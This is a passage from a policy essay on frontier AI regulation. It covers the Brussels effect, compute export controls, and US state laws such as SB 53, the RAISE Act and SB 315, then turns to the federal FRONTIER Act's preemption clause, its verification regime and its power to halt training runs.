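A large market pulls in the opposite direction, because a lab that wants to sell there has to accept its rules. If making separate versions for other markets costs too much, the lab may follow those rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", and *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* describes it as the EU's ability to raise product standards in other markets by adopting ambitious ones itself. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Apple, which switched its phones to USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them.

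Let P be the lab's yearly profit from the strict market before the cost of the rules, and C the cost of complying there. Let S be the added cost of keeping a separate version for that market, and W the added cost of following its rules everywhere else. The lab stays in the market if

P > C + (the smaller of S and W)

If it stays, it applies the rules worldwide when W is less than S.

A hypothetical lab earns $4 billion a year in Europe and spends $0.3 billion complying with the rules there. Making a separate version would cost another $0.5 billion, while following the European rules everywhere would cost another $0.2 billion. The lab stays, applies the rules worldwide and keeps $3.5 billion.

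Now suppose the EU makes the lab wait three months before releasing each new model. Waiting everywhere would cost the lab $6 billion in lost customers, while arranging a later release date for Europe alone would cost almost nothing. The lab would therefore delay the model only in Europe.

A limit on training is different because a lab either trains the model or doesn't, so it can't comply by selling a separate version in one market. If the EU closed its market to any lab that exceeded the limit, and giving up the stronger model would cost this lab $10 billion elsewhere, more than its profit in Europe, the lab would leave Europe and train the model. Closing a market deters a lab only if the lab would lose more profit there than it would lose elsewhere by complying. Other markets that adopt the same limit strengthen the deterrent because they add to the profit at stake and leave the lab fewer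 places to sell the stronger model.

Labs with large investments think about future profits as well as this year's. This makes both the European market and winning the race more valuable to them, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

### Europe and California so far

Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views of whether Europe's AI rules will spread to other countries as its charger rules did. Christoph contrasts the AI Act with the EU's privacy law. To comply with the privacy law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process data, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. Under the AI Act, Christoph argues, a lab can use the same model everywhere, which is the expensive part, and change only the documents, giving European customers a full risk assessment and everyone else the legal minimum. The other view, which Schwab and colleagues take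 from a 2025 paper by Iradukunda, is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market would cost so much that the code becomes the worldwide baseline for the labs that signed it.

The two views are closer than they look, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing risks may eventually mean changing the model. He adds that Europe has to specify what it wants early enough to influence the design. The Brussels effect is therefore most likely for safeguards that a lab builds in during training and least likely for paperwork. Still, paperwork prepared for Europe can also be used elsewhere. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage*, describes a compliance team that has to choose between a set of documents for Europe alone and one that other regulators could also understand and accept.

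California's influence works mainly through disclosure. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. A lab can't publish a framework only for Californians, so someone in Nairobi can read it for free too. But Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison which found that the law's two main categories, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in the EU's AI Act. A lab may therefore have to assess the same model twice.

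It is hard to show that either law changed what labs do. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, before either law had passed, so a lab may satisfy the law with a framework it already had. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* warns against judging the Act's influence by how many companies mention it in their policies, and proposes looking at whether people can challenge harmful outcomes. In 2025, Lancieri and colleagues wrote that a Brussels effect for AI was unlikely in the short to medium term because governments treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy.

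Other governments have adopted Europe's terms more than its legal obligations. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier lab of their own, including the EU. Sixteen address at least three of the study's four subjects: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and more than half of those are from the EU and Brazil. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions requires developers to evaluate their models. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills that would, but none has passed.

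A country without such powers can still contribute. Schwab and colleagues suggest it could record serious incidents under the EU code's categories of harm and share the records with the AI Office, which can demand answers from the lab. The AI Office would then have a source of information that doesn't depend on the lab. They also warn that the richer side tends to set the agenda in such partnerships.

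### A club that penalises outsiders

A market's rules can't reach a lab that doesn't want to sell there, such as one that works for its own government or uses its models only internally. This weakness affects a national or European framework as much as a group of independent regulators. Only a worldwide framework would avoid it, but that would require governments to agree, and the difficulty of getting such agreement has delayed climate treaties for decades.

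To make countries want to consent, the economist William Nordhaus proposed in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that a club of countries agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon went into each product, which keeps it simple and spreads its effect across the outsider's whole economy. If a country exports $200 billion of goods a year to the club, a 3% tariff could cost it up to about $6 billion, so it could be better off joining if cutting emissions costs $4 billion. In Nordhaus's model, only coalitions that did very little were stable without a penalty, while small tariffs could hold together a large coalition that made deep cuts. A higher carbon price makes the club harder to sustain because it raises the cost of joining but not the tariff.

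An AI club would probably restrict access to computing power instead of general trade. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes four institutions that rest on control of computing power, including a non-proliferation treaty for AI. National regulators could require data centres to report how customers use them and require advance approval for risky projects, while an international agency harmonised and monitored their rules. The club could then reserve advanced chips, rented computing and access to its members' markets for countries that took part.

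A ban on chip sales would be a harsher penalty than a 3% tariff, but harder to keep up. Governments collect money from a tariff, whereas chipmakers lose sales under a ban and will lobby against it. A ban also gives outsiders a reason to make their own chips, and they can keep using the ones they already have. If membership meant giving up a lead in AI, a great power might prefer almost any penalty to joining.

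Aviation already has a club of this kind. The EU deals with weak jurisdictions by refusing entry to airlines from countries with poor safety oversight, which works because an airline has to land in Europe to do business there. According to the Toda Peace Institute, Amodei likes to compare frontier models to aircraft, in that they should pass independent tests before release and be grounded if they fail. But a model can attack a European network from a server in another country, so a club has to control what labs need to build the model.

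### The American rule on renting chips

The United States already controls much of the supply of those chips, and in November 2026 it used that position unilaterally. A new rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security aims to stop companies from getting around export controls by renting chips in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

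The rule covers advanced chips sent to any data centre outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the data centre gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or 21 other countries under an American arms embargo. Subsidiaries of those companies count too. If a data centre won't say who its customers are, the supplier is presumed to know. Data centres that already serve such companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

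The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. That is equivalent to 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to the National Law Review. If those chips ran at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would take a little over a year to perform the 10^25 operations at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips for small projects, but probably not enough to train a competitive frontier model before it was out of date. The company could try to split the work among several data centres, but the rule counts linked centres together.

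The rule also treats other countries much as a climate club does. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department will watch for governments that tolerate evasion and could respond by restricting imports or blacklisting companies. Chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, though American companies that file reports are exempt.

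But Nordhaus's tariff ends when a country joins the club, whereas China has no club to join that would lift this rule or the earlier chip controls. A Malaysian data centre faces the same limit whether it rents to a careful Chinese lab or a reckless one. The rule shows that one government can use a bottleneck without a treaty, and that it will probably do so for its own purposes.

The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so under its terms a Chinese company could still rent chips in Texas. It also removed a January 2025 control on exporting model weights that officials had never enforced. Its legal basis is uncertain, because a court could decide that the Bureau needed a new law from Congress before issuing it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau used to advise that renting out computing power fell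 outside its regulations, and that the Bureau had urged Congress to pass a law giving it this authority.

### Whether different rules can do the same job

Some people who favour having many regulators deny that differences between their rules are a weakness. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026), published by Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, draws on 1,041 policy documents from international bodies such as the UN, NATO and the African Union. Turbov expected these bodies to have different priorities, but found that their priorities were similar and their methods differed. On transparency, for example, the Asia-Pacific forum APEC relies on officials who authorise the use of AI in advance, while the Southeast Asian group ASEAN wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them. The African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. Turbov calls such rules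 functionally equivalent because each lets people examine and contest a decision. Countries could accept one another's rules on that basis without agreeing on a single text, and if a dispute blocked one forum, the others could continue.

This is a good answer to companies that want one set of rules merely for convenience, but a weaker answer to the problem of labs moving to the weakest jurisdiction. Policy documents record governments' stated aims, and the survey by Schwab and colleagues shows that governments seldom turn these into duties for developers. Two rules are also equivalent only if both work. A country that requires tests and one that only recommends them may have the same aim, but a lab can avoid testing in the second.

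Having many forums also helps whoever can choose among them. Cihon and colleagues found that the United States led most of the successful attempts to move an issue to a friendlier forum. Poorer countries wanted a UN trade body to handle intellectual property, but rich countries resisted and eventually moved the subject to the World Trade Organization despite the poorer countries' protests. AI companies may be able to do the same. Leading firms joined the expert group on AI at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, but don't seem to have given the UN's forum on internet governance the same priority.

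The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* goes further than Turbov and advises people to stop waiting for global governance. It predicts that the rules that matter will come from the places that use AI, such as banks making credit decisions and laboratories developing diagnostics. The claim covers only the adoption of AI, not infrastructure such as chips and data centres. It is persuasive within that limit, but it doesn't address a training run in a country with no rules.

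Supporters of a single framework can narrow their claim in the same way. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, describes a plan for worldwide thresholds that would cover only four extreme risks. Governments would share a list of those risks, a threshold based on computing power, tests before deployment and a system for reporting incidents. The plan comes from a report whose main author, Sundeep Waslekar, rejects central regulation of anything beyond those four risks.

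The plan requires much less of countries than a general AI treaty would, so more of them might accept it, and local regulators could keep their own rules on hiring, medicine and credit. The United States and China would still have to join, and each would have to trust the other's tests. Tests before deployment would also come too late for a model that a lab uses only internally, so the threshold would have to apply when training begins.

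## American state laws and the attempt to replace them with one federal law

Waslekar's plan would leave only the most serious risks to a single framework. American politicians are arguing over a similar division between the federal government and the states. Three states have passed laws on frontier models while Congress has passed none, and the leading federal bill would take much of the work on catastrophic risk away from the states.

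### Three state laws with the same core

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and amended it in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in mid-2026. California and New York put the main duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

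| Law | Main duties | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Not required |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents, accept oversight by the Department of Financial Services | Not required |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same transparency duties | Required from 2028 |

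A lab has 15 days to report a serious incident to California but only 72 hours to report one to New York. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each state's attorney general enforces its law. California can fine a lab up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine it up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a lab up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is far more for any of the leading labs.

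Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring audits. According to Fortune (2026), an independent auditor must check whether a lab follows its own policies. A lab with weak policies could therefore pass by following them.

The state laws are similar enough to answer much of the complaint that they form a patchwork. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) calls the differences between the first two, California's and New York's, minor but meaningful, and stresses their "overwhelming convergence". A lab that reports every incident within 72 hours meets both deadlines. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* expects many labs to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live, so three large states may set policy for the country. Even *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the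 American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

As state laws converge, they become less able to back one another up, because a state that copies California's text also copies its gaps. Under SB 53, a lab has to report that it lost control of a model only if someone died or was injured. The break-ins of summer 2026 injured nobody, so they may not have been reportable on that ground.

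### What the patchwork costs

State legislatures considered more than 1,500 AI bills in 2026 and passed about 150 AI-related laws in 2025, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). The patchwork is less of a problem for frontier labs than these numbers suggest, because many of the bills deal with matters such as chatbots for children or faked images, and only three states have frontier safety laws.

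No one seems to have published a measurement of what labs have spent complying with those three laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimates that displacing state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's chief economist expects because companies would adopt AI faster. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also doesn't measure what any company pays to comply.

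Fifty separate state laws would burden challengers more than leaders. In a hypothetical case where each law cost a lab $2 million a year, the total would be $100 million. That is about 0.1% of what Anthropic raised on the stock market in November, but a fifth of the yearly revenue of a lab just above the $500 million threshold. Engine, which represents start-ups, adds in *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* that laws on the biggest models also affect small companies that build on them.

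Contradictory duties would be worse than repeated ones, because a company cannot obey both, however much it spends. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example that Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, gave at a panel in Washington on 1 December. Online safety rules can require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it may collect or keep to do so. This difficulty is real, but it concerns children's safety online, which the leading federal bill would leave to the states. Schruers also fears that states will define AI products differently. That could cause trouble even for frontier labs, though the first three laws give little sign of it so far.

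In a comparison of the California and New York bills, CCIA argued that mandatory independent audits would impose inflexible costs without making anyone safer, and noted that the EU's code lets some companies assess themselves instead. If that is right, one federal audit would cost less than several state audits but wouldn't improve safety either.

### Attempts to displace state laws without a federal standard

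In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz tried to use a budget bill to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. States that regulated AI heavily would have lost access to some federal broadband money. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the provision. Republican leaders then considered adding a similar ban to the annual defence bill, but had dropped the idea by early December, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025).

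On 11 December 2025, President Trump acted without Congress by issuing Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the broadband fund. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from both parties, including Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who argued that an executive order can't block states. Such an order directs federal agencies, but they still need a supporting law or court ruling to override a state. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reported that by May, several agencies had not delivered work required by the order, including the Commerce Department's list of onerous laws.

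Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over a 2024 Colorado law that required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions, such as whom to hire. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removes many important safety and testing requirements. The suits may not be why Colorado replaced the law, because Polis had doubts about the original when he signed it and the legislature had already postponed it once. But a lawsuit can add pressure on a state even if the federal government never wins it.

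On 1 July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would declare a law like Colorado's "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. By the end of November, neither the FTC's theory nor the Justice Department's task force had led to a court ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

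The White House has also stopped a state bill by writing a letter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, and the bill died in the Senate. The White House's opposition evidently didn't hurt Fiefia with his own party's voters, since he went on to defeat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

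All these attempts would have removed or weakened state rules without replacing them with federal ones, so they are poor evidence about how a single framework would work.

### The June draft and the July bill

A serious federal alternative arrived on 4 June 2026. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They later divided most of it into eleven bills and put the rules for frontier labs into a separate one, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. People often mix up the draft and the bill, but they differ in important ways:

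| | Discussion draft, June | FRONTIER Act as introduced, July |
|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those that specifically regulate how developers build AI models | New duties on AI developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| Duration | Three years, unless Congress renewed it | No time limit |
| Federal overseer | CAISI, the testing office in the Commerce Department | A new under secretary of commerce for AI security |
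| Whistleblowers | Protected | No protection |

Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would bar states from regulating how companies build models and, in exchange, require the labs to admit licensed auditors every six months. House Democrats who lead on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that it would turn the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling.

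The July bill displaces fewer kinds of state law, but does so permanently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets three levels of duty, and each level includes the duties of the ones above it in this table:

| Developer | Size over the preceding three years | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any size, if it has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
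| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI | Publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, register, summarise the risks of internal use for the government every three months |
| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on developing AI | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess whether its safeguards are adequate |

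The auditor checks whether the lab follows its own framework, as in Illinois, while the independent verification organisation judges whether the framework and the lab's other safeguards are good enough. The verification organisation must report at least every six months and look at models that the lab uses only internally. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

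Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises this arrangement because the law doesn't have to contain technical standards that soon go out of date. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King calls the bill the most promising federal proposal so far. The bill also avoids one weakness of Ball's plan, because a lab that passes an assessment gets no protection from lawsuits.

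But the lab still picks its own verification organisation from those with a licence. The government must revoke an organisation's licence if a lab the organisation approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organisation had warned of the problem and the lab ignored the warning. This discourages leniency, but people harmed in a catastrophe could sue the organisation only for wilful misconduct. An organisation that was merely careless would owe them no damages, though it could still lose its licence.

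The standard of "acceptable" safety is also loose. A lab meets it if a model's expected benefits outweigh the expected damage from its catastrophic risks. For example, a model that would bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 10% chance of causing $500 billion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $50 billion. Many of the people who would suffer the damage might get none of the benefits.

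### A federal power to halt training

The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a lab's development, release or internal use of a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Development includes training, so the secretary could halt a training run. No state law and no part of the EU's AI Act expressly provides that power, and it is missing from every other arrangement described so far.

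The secretary could issue an order based on a preliminary judgment, which would take effect as soon as the lab received it and last up to 45 days. Courts could not suspend this first order unless the lab challenged the law's constitutionality. A final order would need written findings and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only on fresh findings. The lab could challenge the final order in a federal court in Washington. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and people who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

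OpenAI's blueprint would have left the final decision on a release with the lab, so the bill goes well beyond what OpenAI asked for. But the bill gives the whole power to one person, the secretary. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. This would protect labs from improvised orders by other agencies, but if the secretary refused to act, no other agency could step in on that ground.

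That matters because the Commerce Department has other interests in AI. It licenses chip exports, and lawmakers have criticised how it handled Megaspeed, a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia that the department's agents suspected of smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises New York Times reporting that the agents had investigated for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The episode shows why critics would want somebody else to be able to act, though it doesn't prove improper influence.

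### What the bill's ceiling would remove

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reports. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the section's targets. States would keep their general laws, such as those on fraud and privacy, as well as their rules on child protection, how people and businesses use AI, and the state's own purchases.

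On 18 November California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations that would require independent safety testing at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment (Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). This is stricter than the federal bill, which requires outside assessments of the very large labs but not tests at each stage. A federal ceiling would prevent California from imposing the requirement, even if the federal assessments turned out to be worthless, whereas a federal floor would allow it.

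Two other parts of Newsom's plan might survive the ceiling: letting the state order an emergency shutdown and letting it cap AI that improves itself. Neither fits neatly into the three areas, and the rule that makes the commerce secretary's procedure exclusive binds only federal officials. A court might still decide that a state shutdown order conflicts with the federal system. But as written, the bill restricts California's power to check labs more clearly than its power to stop them. It would be odd to leave California with a shutdown power but take away the information it needs to use that power well.

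The ceiling protects anyone who builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only to those who have used more than 10^26 operations. If a lab found a way to build a dangerous model with less computing power, federal law would not cover it, and states could not require the lab to disclose the model's risks. The under secretary could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it.

The bill also does not delay section 9, so states would lose their powers as soon as the bill became law, but labs would have a year to publish frameworks and hire auditors. The verification organisations might take about 18 months to begin, because the government would have 180 days to write rules for them and labs would then have a year from the first licence. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date, asked Congress in a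 statement published by Capitol Releases not to displace state laws until their replacements are ready.

The federal rules could also fail in court. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls it a bold bet to replace named state laws with federal rules that might not survive judicial review. If judges struck down the reporting duties but left section 9 in place, labs would have neither federal nor state duties on some subjects until Congress acted again.

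The bill does keep one useful form of overlap. State attorneys general can ask to receive the reports that labs and verification organisations send to the federal government. They can then sue a lab for breaking the federal reporting and verification rules, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, much more than California can impose now. Texas or New York could therefore punish a lab when the federal government failed to act.

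However, the states could enforce only federal rules, so they couldn't help if those rules were too weak. They would also have to give way whenever the US attorney general sued over the same violation, so a federal government that wanted to protect a lab could sue first and settle for a small sum.

If the federal regulator did its job well, these losses would matter less, and fifty state regimes would mostly add expense. They could also block safe releases by mistake. If every state could halt a release nationwide, and each independently blocked 1% of safe releases, about 40% of safe releases would be blocked by at least one state. In practice, most states could only keep a model from their own residents, but fifty regulators would still compete for the same scarce experts and take up the time of the labs' safety staff.

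In some respects the federal bill is also stricter than the state laws. It would require a lab to report any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt, so it would probably cover break-ins like those of 2026. In its March 2026 framework, quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, the White House argues that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" and that states should not regulate it. For catastrophic risk, this is a reasonable argument for federal rules but a weaker one for forbidding stricter state rules, since people in California would suffer from a disaster wherever the lab was.

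### Trahan's floor

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum, so states could keep more protective laws. She has not released the full text. According to Lau and colleagues, Politico reported that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

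Someone would have to decide which laws are "more protective", and a law can be stricter in one place and weaker in another. California's SB 53 allows 15 days for most incident reports, while the July bill allows 72 hours, but only SB 53 protects whistleblowers. If a judge compared each law as a whole, California might keep all of SB 53 or lose all of it. If the judge compared them clause by clause, California would lose its deadline but keep its whistleblower protection. The second method is much better for safety, and the text should require it.

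Some clauses are hard to compare even that way. For example, a state might require labs to publish more about their security tests, which would help both outside researchers and attackers. Judges could take years to settle such questions, and different courts could disagree. A federal agency would decide faster, but under an administration that opposes state AI laws, it could declare them all weaker than the federal law.

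American car regulation shows both the promise and the danger of this approach. Under the Clean Air Act, California may set stricter limits on pollution from new cars if the Environmental Protection Agency grants it a waiver. Other states may copy California's limits but can't write their own, so carmakers face two standards at most. A similar rule for AI would remove most of the patchwork of state laws and still leave one strong state regulator as a backup. But the federal government can withdraw a state's right to be stricter. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump cancelled three of California's waivers.

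### The argument on 1 December and the new Congress

Schruers, Fiefia and Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, debated the question at the Washington panel. Schruers said the goal is a harmonised national approach for companies, not preemption itself. He warned that inconsistent rules are most expensive for small businesses and could lead some services to withdraw from certain states. A federal floor alone wouldn't create the harmonised approach he wants, because any state could still set stricter rules.

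Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" that try out policies Congress can copy. He wants them to keep authority over subjects such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety, and wants the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. The July bill divides authority in a similar way. But Fiefia also plans to reintroduce his Utah bill on safety plans and incident reports, and section 9 would block much of it. He objected to the June draft's three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies even more strongly to the bill that replaced that draft, which has no end date.

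Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections nationally. Courts would then apply ordinary conflict preemption, under which a state rule gives way when a company can't obey both laws or when the state rule obstructs the federal one. This would resolve true contradictions without a special preemption clause, and a strong federal law would give states less reason to add to it. Butler wrote in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there was no evidence that AI companies can't comply with existing laws. The industry hasn't produced a measured cost of compliance since then, which supports Butler's claim, though the strictest state duties, such as Illinois's audits, haven't begun.

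The midterm elections strengthened Trahan's side. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House from January and 56 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, when Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats would then need at least four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. They would also need President Trump's signature, since they are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Trump has demanded one federal standard in place of fifty state ones, so he may veto a bill that lets stricter state laws survive.

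Fiefia was not confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year, and Butler did not expect it to. The states may move faster. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and the longer Congress waits, the more state laws a federal bill will have to displace or accommodate.

### How a floor combines the two designs

A good federal minimum would give supporters of a single framework much of what they want. A lab that moved from California to a state with no AI law would still have to meet it, and the commerce secretary could stop a dangerous training run in any state. Supporters of many regulators would keep a backup, because a state could add rules if the federal minimum proved too weak.

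The backup would still depend partly on the federal system. State and federal officials would read the same reports from the same verification organisations, so one organisation's mistake could mislead all of them. California could reduce this risk with the separate system of AI auditors it has already voted to create, but it would lose much of that system under the July bill's ceiling.

A floor protects a state's legal freedom to act, but the federal government could still sue the state or threaten its funding. Utah and Colorado both backed down before any court had ruled against them. Large states with their own experts and money are harder to pressure, so California and New York would probably provide most of the backup for everyone else.

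Stopping a training run remains the hardest case. A lab based in San Francisco can train its models in a Texas data centre, and it isn't clear how far a Californian order would reach there. If Texas had no law of its own, only the commerce secretary would clearly have the authority to stop the run.
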